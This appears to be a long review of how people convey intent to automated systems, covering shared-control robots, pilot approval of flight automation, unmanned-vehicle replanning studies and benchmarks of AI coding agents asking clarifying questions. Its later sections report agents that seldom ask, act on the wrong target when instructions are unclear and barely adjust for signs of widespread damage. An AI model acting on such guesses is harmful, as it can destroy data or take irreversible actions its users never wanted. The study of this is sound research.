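In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026), the robot infers the operator's goal from joystick movements and where the operator looks on a screen. The operator's share of control is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about that goal, divided by the highest possible entropy. In the two-cup example, the robot's share, a, would be 0.14 after the second movement and 0.54 after the third, which is more cautious than the values in the table.

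Genua and colleagues tested goal inference with 20 people, who used a game controller to pick items from a container in a set order. The robot had a list of six possible items. One comparison method pulled the robot's hand toward all the items, with a pull that depended on how close each one was. The other had the correct item specified in advance but let the operator steer without help until the hand was near it.

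| Method | Time per item | Total joystick input | "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) | "The robot understood my intentions" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inferred from joystick and gaze | 4.4 seconds | 19.7 | 5.65 | 6.35 |
| Goal given in advance, help only when close | 11.2 seconds | 49.8 | 5.80 | 6.10 |
| Pull toward all nearby items | 24.7 seconds | 108.1 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

The method that inferred the goal was much faster than the one given the goal in advance, and the small difference in operators' sense of control was not statistically significant. Faster help therefore does not always reduce the sense of control. But the inference method was faster at least partly because it helped earlier, so the result doesn't show that inferring a goal works better than receiving it.

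People also rated the two methods almost equally for understanding their intentions, although only one inferred them. The ratings probably reflect how well the robot's movements suited people rather than how much information people had conveyed to it. The inference method took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in an item. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested it without gaze input, so the joystick's contribution is unknown.

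### Brief instructions instead of steering

An operator can also correct a moving robot without steering it continuously. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drives delivery robots along sidewalks. When the system needs help, the operator can take over with a joystick or give a higher-level instruction by typing a phrase, drawing a path on the video, or drawing an arrow for speed and direction.

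The main comparison of these options involved no human operators. Ma and colleagues used 29 recorded scenes and gave the system unreliable waypoints. Software judged when a person would have had to step in, either because the planned path hit an obstacle or because it departed from the route that a human driver had originally taken. These are the results when each full takeover lasts two seconds:

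| Form of human input | Share of time under human control | Interventions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual takeover | 22.4% | 7.0 |
| Typed phrase | 12.5% | 10.2 |
| Arrow | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| Drawn path | 7.7% | 9.0 |

Typed phrases cut the time under human control by 44%, but the number of interventions rose by almost half. Ma and colleagues describe the 44% as a fall in how often people take over, but it is a fall in the number of video frames under human control. During a longer takeover, the person also deals with any other problems that come up while they are driving, whereas a short instruction leaves those problems for a later intervention. High-level instruction would therefore save effort for someone who is already watching, but might be less suitable for someone trying to do other work.

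Ma and colleagues also ran a pilot with a real robot on 16 sidewalk routes totaling 2.8 km. People controlled the robot 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.74% to 16.9% for three other navigation systems. The pilot did not compare manual takeovers with high-level instructions.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the goals on the robot's list, so a goal that is not on the list keeps a probability of zero however the operator moves the joystick.

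Suppose the operator in the two-cup example wants a sugar bowl far to the right, which the designer left off the list. After the first movement straight ahead, they move the hand 20 cm directly to the right, in two steps. This is a poor route to either cup, with a total detour of 17 cm for the right cup and 33 cm for the left. But the route fits the right cup better, so that cup's probability rises to 90%. The robot then takes 80% of the control and pulls the hand back toward a cup the operator doesn't want.

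A designer could add a "none of these" option, so that the robot returns control when every listed goal fits badly. The operator could then reach the sugar bowl by steering without the robot's help, but the robot would still not have identified what they were reaching for.

Experiments with a fixed set of objects cannot show how often an operator wants something outside the robot's list, because the experimenters choose the operator's goals from that list. Identifying one item out of six gave Genua and colleagues' robot at most 2.6 bits of information about the operator's intent. The study did not allow for an operator who wanted a seventh item or wanted to leave the container alone.

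*A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that partly avoids the problem. The robot has a map and a final destination but no list of places the operator may want to visit on the way. When the operator steers away from the planned route, the robot predicts a cone-shaped area ahead where they are probably going, then plans a new route through it to the final destination. Once the new route suits the operator, they can let go of the joystick.

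Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor entirely on simulated operators, then tested it on ten people, who each had to find three markers in a mock search-and-rescue task. Average joystick time fell from 130.3 seconds under direct control to 51.6 with the predictor. Average completion time fell from 132.1 to 102.4 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone used direct control first, so practice may explain part of both improvements. A simple rule for drawing the cone reduced joystick time to 57.4 seconds, so most of the saving did not depend on the trained predictor.

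The cone lets the operator lead the robot to a place that nobody listed. But the robot doesn't learn why the operator chose that place, so the operator has to steer toward the next marker too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can misread an operator who backs up or takes a quick look before committing to a route.

Constraints missing from the robot's model cause a similar problem. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* gives the example of an operator who knows to be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues, while the robot may lack this information. Suppose that after the second movement in the two-cup example, the operator goes around a glass by moving 6 cm back to the left and 8 cm ahead. They still want the right cup, but the probability the model assigns to it falls from 72% to 50%. The model cannot represent care around the glass, so it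 treats the detour as evidence about which cup the operator wants.

Learning from data can replace a handwritten list of goals. However, in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note that learned models often struggle with intentions outside their training data. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses no list of goals; when the operator intervenes, the robot blends their action with the one it had predicted, carries out the result and trains on it. If the operator steers around glasses often enough, the robot could change how it moves near them. But it might also learn to avoid empty glasses, or fail to avoid a full bowl of soup.

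Blending lets operators act on wishes that the robot cannot represent. The term (1 − a) u_human passes their movements to the arm whatever their purpose, so they can steer around the glass or toward the sugar bowl while the robot's share is small. An agent working alone between checkpoints receives no such input. But operators have to make these movements themselves, and they have less influence as the robot becomes more confident, even when that confidence is misplaced.

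## Pilots and unmanned-vehicle operators who approve a machine's plans

For most of an airline flight, the pilots enter a route, an altitude or a speed, and the autopilot flies the plane with the flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates how to fly it. Instead of making constant small corrections, as the joystick users did with their robots, pilots have to judge what these systems are about to do and then let them do it. Researchers have studied this kind of approval in experiments with pilots and later with people in charge of several unmanned vehicles. It is the closest older counterpart to approving the actions of an AI agent that stops at checkpoints.

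### What pilots miss when they consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while air traffic control sent a series of clearances (instructions such as "descend to 11,000 feet"). The pilot could reject the aircraft systems' proposed response to a clearance or intervene afterward. Every descent contained a different planted conflict. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, and the action went ahead with their consent.

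In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, while in an implementation conflict, the automation carries out an acceptable clearance in a way the pilot did not expect or want. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides both types further. The examples in the last column apply its categories to the customer database.

| Conflict | What is wrong | In the database job |
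|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another limit on the flight | The plan deletes invoices that the company must keep by law |
| Goal: impossible | The clearance doesn't fit the aircraft's current state, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above it | The plan moves records to a table that no longer exists |
| Implementation: less | The automation does less than the pilot expects | The agent merges duplicates only if their names match exactly |
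| Implementation: more | The automation does more than the pilot expects | The agent merges duplicates and discards the sales team's notes on them |
| Implementation: different | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | The agent corrects addresses by overwriting the originals |

Pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

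Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers delete altitude limits that still apply. A pilot has programmed a descent with altitude limits along the way, and air traffic control then moves the landing to a parallel runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, these computers delete all the limits, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, where the old limits would make no sense. For a parallel runway, the limits still apply, and air traffic control expects the aircraft to meet them. Pilots often don't notice the deletion and miss an assigned altitude.

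The pilot agreed to a change of runway, and the computer made one without any malfunction. The pilot's wish to keep the altitude limits was part of the specification gap. The designers had filled that part with a guess about what pilots usually want, and the computer had no way to check this guess with the pilot. A manager who approves the line "remove inactive accounts" has likewise agreed only to a goal, and the agent still has to choose a definition of "inactive" and decide whether "remove" means archive or delete.

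Olson traces many of the misses to how pilots read their instruments. In highly automated cockpits, pilots have moved away from scanning everything and instead check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. They may notice when the automation does too little, because the expected change fails to appear, but when it does something extra, they have no reason to look where that change would show. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who did open the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

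Time pressure made detection worse. Olson cites research showing that people in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had little time to set it up. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn back the way it had come. The crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

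Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation to the causes of missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation is harder to explain as a cause, since distrust might make pilots check more carefully. The experiments also compared text with graphic displays, but Olson does not list display format among the causes when summarizing the results. Olson puts more weight on the automation's failure to give effective feedback about its goals and actions.

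How a clearance gets into the computers also matters. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances automatically, sparing pilots from entering them. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. When the aircraft climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot, because they had lost track of their current altitude. Entering the number by hand apparently led pilots to compare the instruction with the state of the aircraft. An agent that turns a short request into a long plan with an approve button may also remove this check by sparing the operator the work of entering the details.

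Approval is also a weak defense against something the machine left out. In another study that Olson cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that didn't account for where hazardous weather was heading. Even pilots who object may find it hard to get the right plan. When pilots of highly automated aircraft reported problems with overriding the automation, more than 75% of the problems were about reprogramming it to do what they wanted, rather than taking manual control.

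Missed conflicts make an approval less informative than it seems. Suppose half of all proposals contain a conflict and the pilot rejects exactly those. Each answer then gives one bit of information about whether the proposal is acceptable. If the pilot misses half of the conflicts, each answer gives only 0.31 bits. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the proposals are good or that the pilot is missing their flaws. The same is true of users of coding agents who rarely reject a plan.

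The pilots could perform worse on ordinary flights than they did in the experiment. All eight descents contained a conflict, so pilots who caught one or two had reason to look for more. Pilots have much less reason to look for conflicts on real flights, where they receive long runs of harmless clearances.

### When a manager by exception should step in

A pilot who must approve a machine's plan at least knows when there is a decision to make, but under management by exception, the person also has to work out whether and when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They prepared the group for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. The group then worked through invented incidents on pictures of future radar displays.

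In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb. Two streams of traffic were crossing in the area, and the rush hour was about to begin. The aircraft had last reported 33,000 feet, but nobody knew at what altitude it would level off, or whether its crew would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to their home base.

One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft. Another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". The group considered asking every pilot to announce each maneuver beforehand, but that would overload a busy controller with messages. Taking control of only the aircraft in front could make matters worse, because nobody would know what the uncontrolled ones behind them would do. A general warning would give pilots little information, since nobody could predict the silent aircraft's path. Eventually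 one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods conclude that managing by exception puts the controller in a double bind. Early on, the controller can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so any intervention has to cover many of them and is hard to justify. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves less time, and the controller then has to give detailed orders to a few aircraft as the situation worsens. Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary.

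An alarm doesn't solve this, because someone has to set its threshold, and Dekker and Woods argue that such thresholds typically trigger alarms too early or too late. Automated control caused similar trouble at a Dutch steelworks in the 1970s. Supervisors could see little of what the system was doing and were unsure how their intervention would interact with its corrections, so they often let problems grow. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine report continuously when it needs more effort to stay on target, so that the supervisor can investigate while the machine can still control the process. Such reports would help less with the specification gap, because an agent that has misunderstood the goal may have no difficulty to report.

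The participants discussed the incidents without a time limit and had only just learned the rules of the imaginary system. Their discussions show what makes the decision hard, but not how often it would go wrong, and they give little support to Dekker and Woods's claim that training could never remove the dilemma. The dilemma is also milder for a process that can wait, such as the overnight database job, than for an aircraft in midair.

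In one of the group's discussions, controllers suggested that telling aircraft in general where not to go was easier than telling each one where to go, and would be enough. A prohibition like this can convey a lot of intent in few words, because it covers cases the person giving it has not thought of. For example, "Delete nothing tonight" would have protected the lapsed customers even if the manager had forgotten them.

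### How often the planner should ask

Mary Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied people who approve plans under constant time pressure. In their simulation, one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles that search an area for hidden targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The operator identifies each target, approves every weapon launch and decides which tasks go into the overall plan. The vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves in a kind of auction. Each vehicle bids according to how much a task would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder gets the task. The operator can create a task, such as searching part of the map, but can't assign it to a particular vehicle.

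When the planner finds a better plan, a button turns green and a sound plays. The operator can open a screen that compares the current schedule with the proposed one, then accept the proposal, reject it, or drag in a task it left out and see whether the planner can fit it in. The vehicles keep following the last approved plan in the meantime.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often these prompts came. The planner could produce a new plan within seconds, but the experimenters let it notify operators only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts increased the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse.

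Operators could also replan whenever they liked. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Those who cooperated with the planner had better results and a lower workload. However, operators chose how much to cooperate, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Participants with video game experience cooperated more, and they may have been better at the task anyway. About 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner.

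Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 operators set the interval between prompts themselves, using an on-screen dial that went from 1 to 360 seconds. Operators could also turn the prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at a different setting each time.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Average interval during the mission | Median interval |
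|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The intervals in the table exclude the ten missions in which someone switched the prompts off. Operators used the dial in 62% of missions, but the starting value still strongly influenced their final setting. Missions that began with more frequent prompts also went significantly worse, although operators could have slowed the prompts down at any time. An earlier paper on the follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), had concluded that operators favor particular intervals wherever they start. The medians better fit the later conclusion that the starting value influences the final setting.

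Whoever sets the default number of checkpoints may therefore largely decide how many there are, even if users can change it. Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint timing model would calculate an interval from error rates and the time a check takes, but many of these operators kept the interval they were given. The best interval also depends on what the operator cares about. Maere and Clare found that with more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well.

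Asking an operator to approve or reject a schedule gives the planner little information about what the operator prefers. The planner proposes a schedule because it scores higher by the planner's own standard, and the operator accepts or rejects it. More prompts let the operator answer more often, but they don't let the operator change that standard.

### Letting operators change what the planner aims for

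In 2012, Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested a control that did provide one. A planner compares schedules with an objective function, a formula that gives each schedule a score. Designers usually decide in advance how much each part of the formula counts. Clare and colleagues let operators change this during the mission for five quantities:

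- Area coverage sends the vehicles to explore as much unsearched ground as possible. They then ignore search tasks that the operator has created and stop actively following known targets.
- Search and loiter tasks are the ones the operator creates, and this quantity rewards schedules that include them.
- Target tracking rewards schedules that keep vehicles on known targets.
- Hostile destruction rewards schedules that send the armed aircraft against hostile targets.
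- Fuel efficiency slows the vehicles down so that they refuel less often.

Of the 30 participants, ten used the original planner, whose fixed objective was to assign as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, while limiting the time vehicles spent switching between tasks. Another ten could select one of the five quantities at a time, and the last ten could use checkboxes to select any combination. Selected quantities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except for hostile destruction, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner would not schedule an attack without the operator's permission.

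Suppose the planner scores schedules with a weighted sum, giving selected criteria a weight of 1 and unselected criteria a weight of 0.05. Schedule A covers 60% of the area and tracks 20% of the known targets, while schedule B covers 30% and tracks 90%. With only area coverage selected, A scores 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.61 and B scores 0.35, so the planner proposes A. With tracking selected as well, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.2, so the planner proposes B.

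One setting of the single-choice control, which has five options, conveys at most 2.3 bits, while the five checkboxes convey at most five bits. The group with the fixed objective had neither control but could still influence the plan by creating search tasks, setting target priorities and dragging tasks into the schedule.

Each person ran two 20-minute missions with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. In the standard mission, the rules of engagement (orders about what to pursue and what is forbidden) stayed the same. In the dynamic mission, new orders arrived by text message every five minutes. Only the operator received them, and the planner could not adapt unless the operator passed them on. The table's last two columns give the settings that seem to fit the orders best.

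| From minute | Orders in the dynamic mission | Best single priority | Boxes to tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets; tracking is low priority; destroy no hostile targets | Area coverage | Area coverage |
| 5 | Search the two southern quadrants; second, track known targets; destroy no hostile targets | Search tasks | Search tasks, tracking |
| 10 | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, destroy hostile targets | Tracking | Tracking, fuel, hostile destruction |
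| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets | Hostile destruction | Hostile destruction, tracking |

Operators couldn't fully express the orders at minute ten with either control. An operator with a single choice had to leave out fuel and hostile targets. An operator with checkboxes could include all three quantities but couldn't say which came first, because every ticked quantity counted the same. Clare and colleagues avoided sliding scales because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, as the operators with the interval dial did. They suggest letting operators rank the quantities in future. In an earlier study they cite, people who could rank the criteria for a resource allocation problem made plans about as good as those made with a more manual tool, and did so in significantly fewer steps.

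### What the extra control changed

The three groups performed about the same overall, with no statistically significant difference in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With only ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The fixed objective may also have suited the missions well enough, especially since operators could still steer the planner with their own search tasks.

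Operators who could select several priorities had better situation awareness by some measures. They answered text-message questions about the mission more accurately than the single-priority group, although their advantage over the fixed-objective group just missed statistical significance. When intelligence reports identified an unknown target as friendly or hostile, both groups with adjustable priorities updated the target correctly more often than the fixed-objective group. Clare and colleagues think that setting the goals kept operators more involved in managing them. If so, letting people convey what they want also helps them keep track of what is going on.

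The additional control did not seem to increase workload. Operators in all three groups were busy for a similar share of the time. In the dynamic mission, the group with several priorities replied faster than the fixed-objective group to both timed text questions. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had expected a similar result, because operators should need fewer mental steps to judge a plan when the planner already uses their objectives.

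The single-priority group changed its settings an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could select several. It made at least one change on 66.8% of its visits to the scheduling screen, compared with 35.5% for the other group. Operators who wanted two priorities at once had to keep switching between them to get an acceptable schedule, and four of the ten complained about this in writing. Each change took effort and was another chance to make a mistake.

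Limiting operators to a single priority did help when the orders contained only one. In the first five minutes of the dynamic mission, when finding new targets mattered most, these operators found more of them than either of the other groups. This is surprising, because operators with checkboxes could have given the planner exactly the same weights by ticking only area coverage. Perhaps they ticked more boxes than the orders called for, and the single-priority limit helped by making operators choose.

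The only three operators who broke the rules of engagement were also in the single-priority group. Each destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes of the dynamic mission, when the orders forbade it. If everyone had been equally likely to do this, the chance of all three being in that group would have been about 3%, and the chance of all three being in any one group about 9%. So the control may have contributed, but the evidence is weak. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant changes made errors more likely, but say inexperience, too little training or poor design could also have been the cause.

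Every weapon launch also needed the operator's approval. The planner could schedule the attack only if hostile destruction was selected, so these operators must have selected it before approving the launch. They had received the order by text message at the start of the mission, and it was still in force. The checkpoint immediately before this irreversible action did not prevent it, because the operators had forgotten or misunderstood the order, or approved the launch without thinking of it.

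Clare and colleagues conclude that adjustable priorities improved adherence to changing orders. Their results only partly support this. They list four measures of adherence and report differences between the groups on two, early targets and forbidden attacks, with the single-priority group doing best on one and worst on the other. They count how often operators changed their settings but not how often the settings matched the current orders, which would have measured the transfer of intent more directly.

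People who could select several priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied than the others with the plans they received. One of them wrote about the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". The five quantities cannot have covered everything this person wanted to tell it. An operator who wanted to keep the vehicles away from a school, for example, could not have selected that as a priority. Clare and colleagues chose the quantities to match the measures they had told operators they would be scored on, but designers don't have such a list in ordinary work.

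Selecting a quantity could also have effects that its label didn't suggest. If an operator created a search task near a harbor and then chose area coverage, the vehicles would have ignored the task. The tutorial may have prepared operators for this, but as with the runway change that deletes altitude limits, an operator can use a control to request one thing and unknowingly cancel another.

### Planning by criteria nobody asked for

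Giving operators more ways to tell a planner what they want may lower their scores. Clare and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned a mission for several unmanned aircraft before it began. The targets, their values and their risks were known, each search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds, and people could spend up to 15 minutes on a plan. Some versions of the software let them change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to get the most target value in the least time.

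A version in which people could not change the weights produced the best plans, judged on value and time alone. In discussions afterward, participants confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time. They still rated the version that gave them the most control over the objective highest, and they trusted its plans more.

Whether the additional control improved the plans depends on whose intent they were supposed to serve. If the instructions covered everything the commander of such a mission would want, the participants weakened the commander's intent by adding their own preferences. But a commander who asks for value and speed would probably also object to losing half the aircraft, and may not think to say so. In that case, the participants' caution filled part of a gap in the instructions, and the scoring penalized them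 for it. Six people are too few to establish how common this is, and a score based on value and time can't distinguish the two cases.

Howe and colleagues took a different approach with a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. No schedule could satisfy every constraint, so the software recommended schedules that violated some of them. The user chose the one that seemed best, then edited it to correct mistakes or make room for an emergency request. Howe and colleagues argued that a formula written in advance could hardly express everything a user considers, partly because the algorithm lacks some of the necessary information. Users could apply those considerations directly to a schedule they could see and change, without having to turn them into weights.

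## AI agents that ask about incomplete instructions

In the flight and unmanned-vehicle experiments, a clearance, a timer or a new plan determined when the operator had a decision to make. Many AI agents can choose that moment themselves by asking a clarifying question. Researchers test how well agents do this by leaving details out of the instructions. Because the researchers know what is missing, they can measure how much the agent's questions make up for it.

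### Measuring what questions recover

The usual experiment starts with a task that has complete instructions and an automatic test of the result. Researchers make a shortened version of the instructions by removing some details, then run the agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets the full instructions. In the second, it gets the shortened version and cannot ask questions. In the third, it gets the shortened version but can question a simulated user, a language model that has the full instructions and plays the person who wrote them.

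*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The language model GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each one for the agent to work from. GPT-4o also played the user, and could answer the agent's questions using the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files to change. If the answer wasn't there, it had to say that it didn't have that information. An agent succeeded if its code passed the project's tests.

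The share of lost performance that questions recover is

recovered share = (success with questions − success without) / (success with full instructions − success without)

where "without" means the shortened instructions and no chance to ask. The share is zero if asking doesn't help and 100% if the agent does as well as it would with full instructions. This is the nearest thing to a direct measure of how much intent reaches an agent through its questions.

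Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used shortened versions of the same 500 issues. They compared a single agent that could ask questions with a pair of agents, one of which wrote the code while the other watched for signs that information was missing. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, gives these results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a version of the paper revised in June 2026:

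| Condition | Issues resolved | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened instructions, no questions | 54.8% | 0% |
| Single agent that can ask | 61.2% | 41% |
| Pair of agents that can ask | 69.4% | 94% |
| Full instructions | 70.4% | 100% |

Removing the details from the instructions lowered the share of issues resolved by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points (41%), and the pair recovered 14.6 (94%). The 94% figure is imprecise because the pair resolved only five fewer issues than the agent with full instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. A second agent might also improve the work in ways unrelated to questions, so a pair with full instructions would be a fairer comparison.

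Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a simpler ratio, success with questions divided by success with full instructions. It was 89% for Claude Sonnet 4, about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. At one point they describe the 80% as a share of the performance gap, but that share would be lower than the ratio. By the same ratio, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Edwards and Schuster's experiment scored 78% without asking any questions.

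The recovered share also depends on what the researchers removed from the instructions. In ClarEval, another benchmark in the article, ambiguous wording cut success on short programming problems from 89% to 9%. When agents can guess most of what is missing, their success rate falls only slightly, so a difference of a few tasks can change the recovered share a lot.

### Noticing that something is missing

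Ambig-SWE measured success using a prompt that required agents to ask questions, because they almost never did so otherwise. The last column comes from this test. A separate test gave each agent either the complete issue or the summary and let it decide whether to ask. One version of the prompt mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask questions, and another strongly encouraged it to.

| Model | Summaries it didn't ask about (neutral / encouraged) | Complete issues it asked about (neutral / encouraged) | Questions per task when required to ask |
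|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% | 2.6 |

Encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of issue apart, but it made Llama ask about nearly every issue and DeepSeek about almost none. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns.

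Edwards and Schuster's pair was more selective. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues, averaging 3.1 per issue, and resolved 66% of those issues, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask. Both resolved about 77% of the other 156, so the pair had mostly skipped issues where the summary was enough. With Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions, but its overall success rate was 69.4%, the same as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

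Some gaps in instructions become visible only once the work is underway. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database-query tasks, each with three to five details that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these details in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instructions. Asking questions only before the work began would therefore have missed most of them.

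Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models could hardly ever pass without asking questions, so the recovered share is roughly the success rate with questions divided by the success rate with full instructions. On the database tasks in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3% with questions and 90.7% with full instructions, a recovered share of about 43%. GPT-5.3-Codex recovered about 6% on the same tasks. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered only about 14%.

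These figures understate how much information got through, because an agent has to clear every obstacle to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of clearing each of four obstacles clears all four only 41% of the time.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original paper, so the leaderboard scores are comparable only with one another. If Fable 5.2, like earlier models, can pass almost none of the tasks without asking, then asking recovers at least three quarters of the performance it loses to missing information.

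The leaderboard's prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs them to ask when they get stuck. Agents ask less in other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left out some of their requirements, mostly on tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of its runs on those tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

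A model may also fail to ask even when it can judge that it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models scenarios in which an agent might send an email, edit a file or buy something. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task itself than when it only judged a proposed action. Testing only a model's judgment about when to ask would therefore overstate how careful it is as an agent.

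*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers coding agents that administer software systems, which is similar to the overnight database job. When an instruction was unclear about the target, agents tended to act on the wrong target, and signs that a mistake would do widespread damage only weakly affected their behavior. The manager therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful about deleting 41,200 customers than about reformatting their phone numbers.

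### Asking about what matters

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the fact that would change its decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The operator knows facts that are missing from the records, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. An optimization program calculates whether each fact changes the best plan. For many of the facts that change the plan, the researchers added a similar fact that doesn't, such as another vehicle's return time.

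Three of the four models asked questions regularly. Before submitting a first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they were only slightly more selective than an agent that asks about everything equally.

Tang and colleagues score plans by their loss, which is zero for the best possible plan and one for a plan that nobody could carry out. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with an average loss on its first plans of 0.60 when it had to ask for missing facts and 0.03 when it had all the facts. It asked an average of 8.2 questions per task. On most of the larger tasks it asked an average of 11.2 but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The experiment had no condition in which agents couldn't ask, so it doesn't give a recovered share.

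Agents would probably do better in ordinary conversation than in this test, because the test's operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher might well say "yes, van 1 has to be back by ten". Without this rule, though, an agent could collect every fact with one question and the test would measure nothing.

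### Information that is not intent

The recovered share includes missing information of every kind, some of which has little to do with what the operator wants. In Ambig-SWE, agents could ask the simulated user which files to change. DeepSeek-V2 resolved 13.2% of issues when it had this information and 4.6% when it didn't. But an agent can find the right files by reading the code, so telling it where they are is technical help and doesn't clarify the operator's intent. By contrast, an agent couldn't find the manager's wish to keep lapsed customers anywhere in the database. The obstacles in HiL-Bench are closer to this second case, since Trinh and colleagues rejected any whose solution an agent could find or guess.

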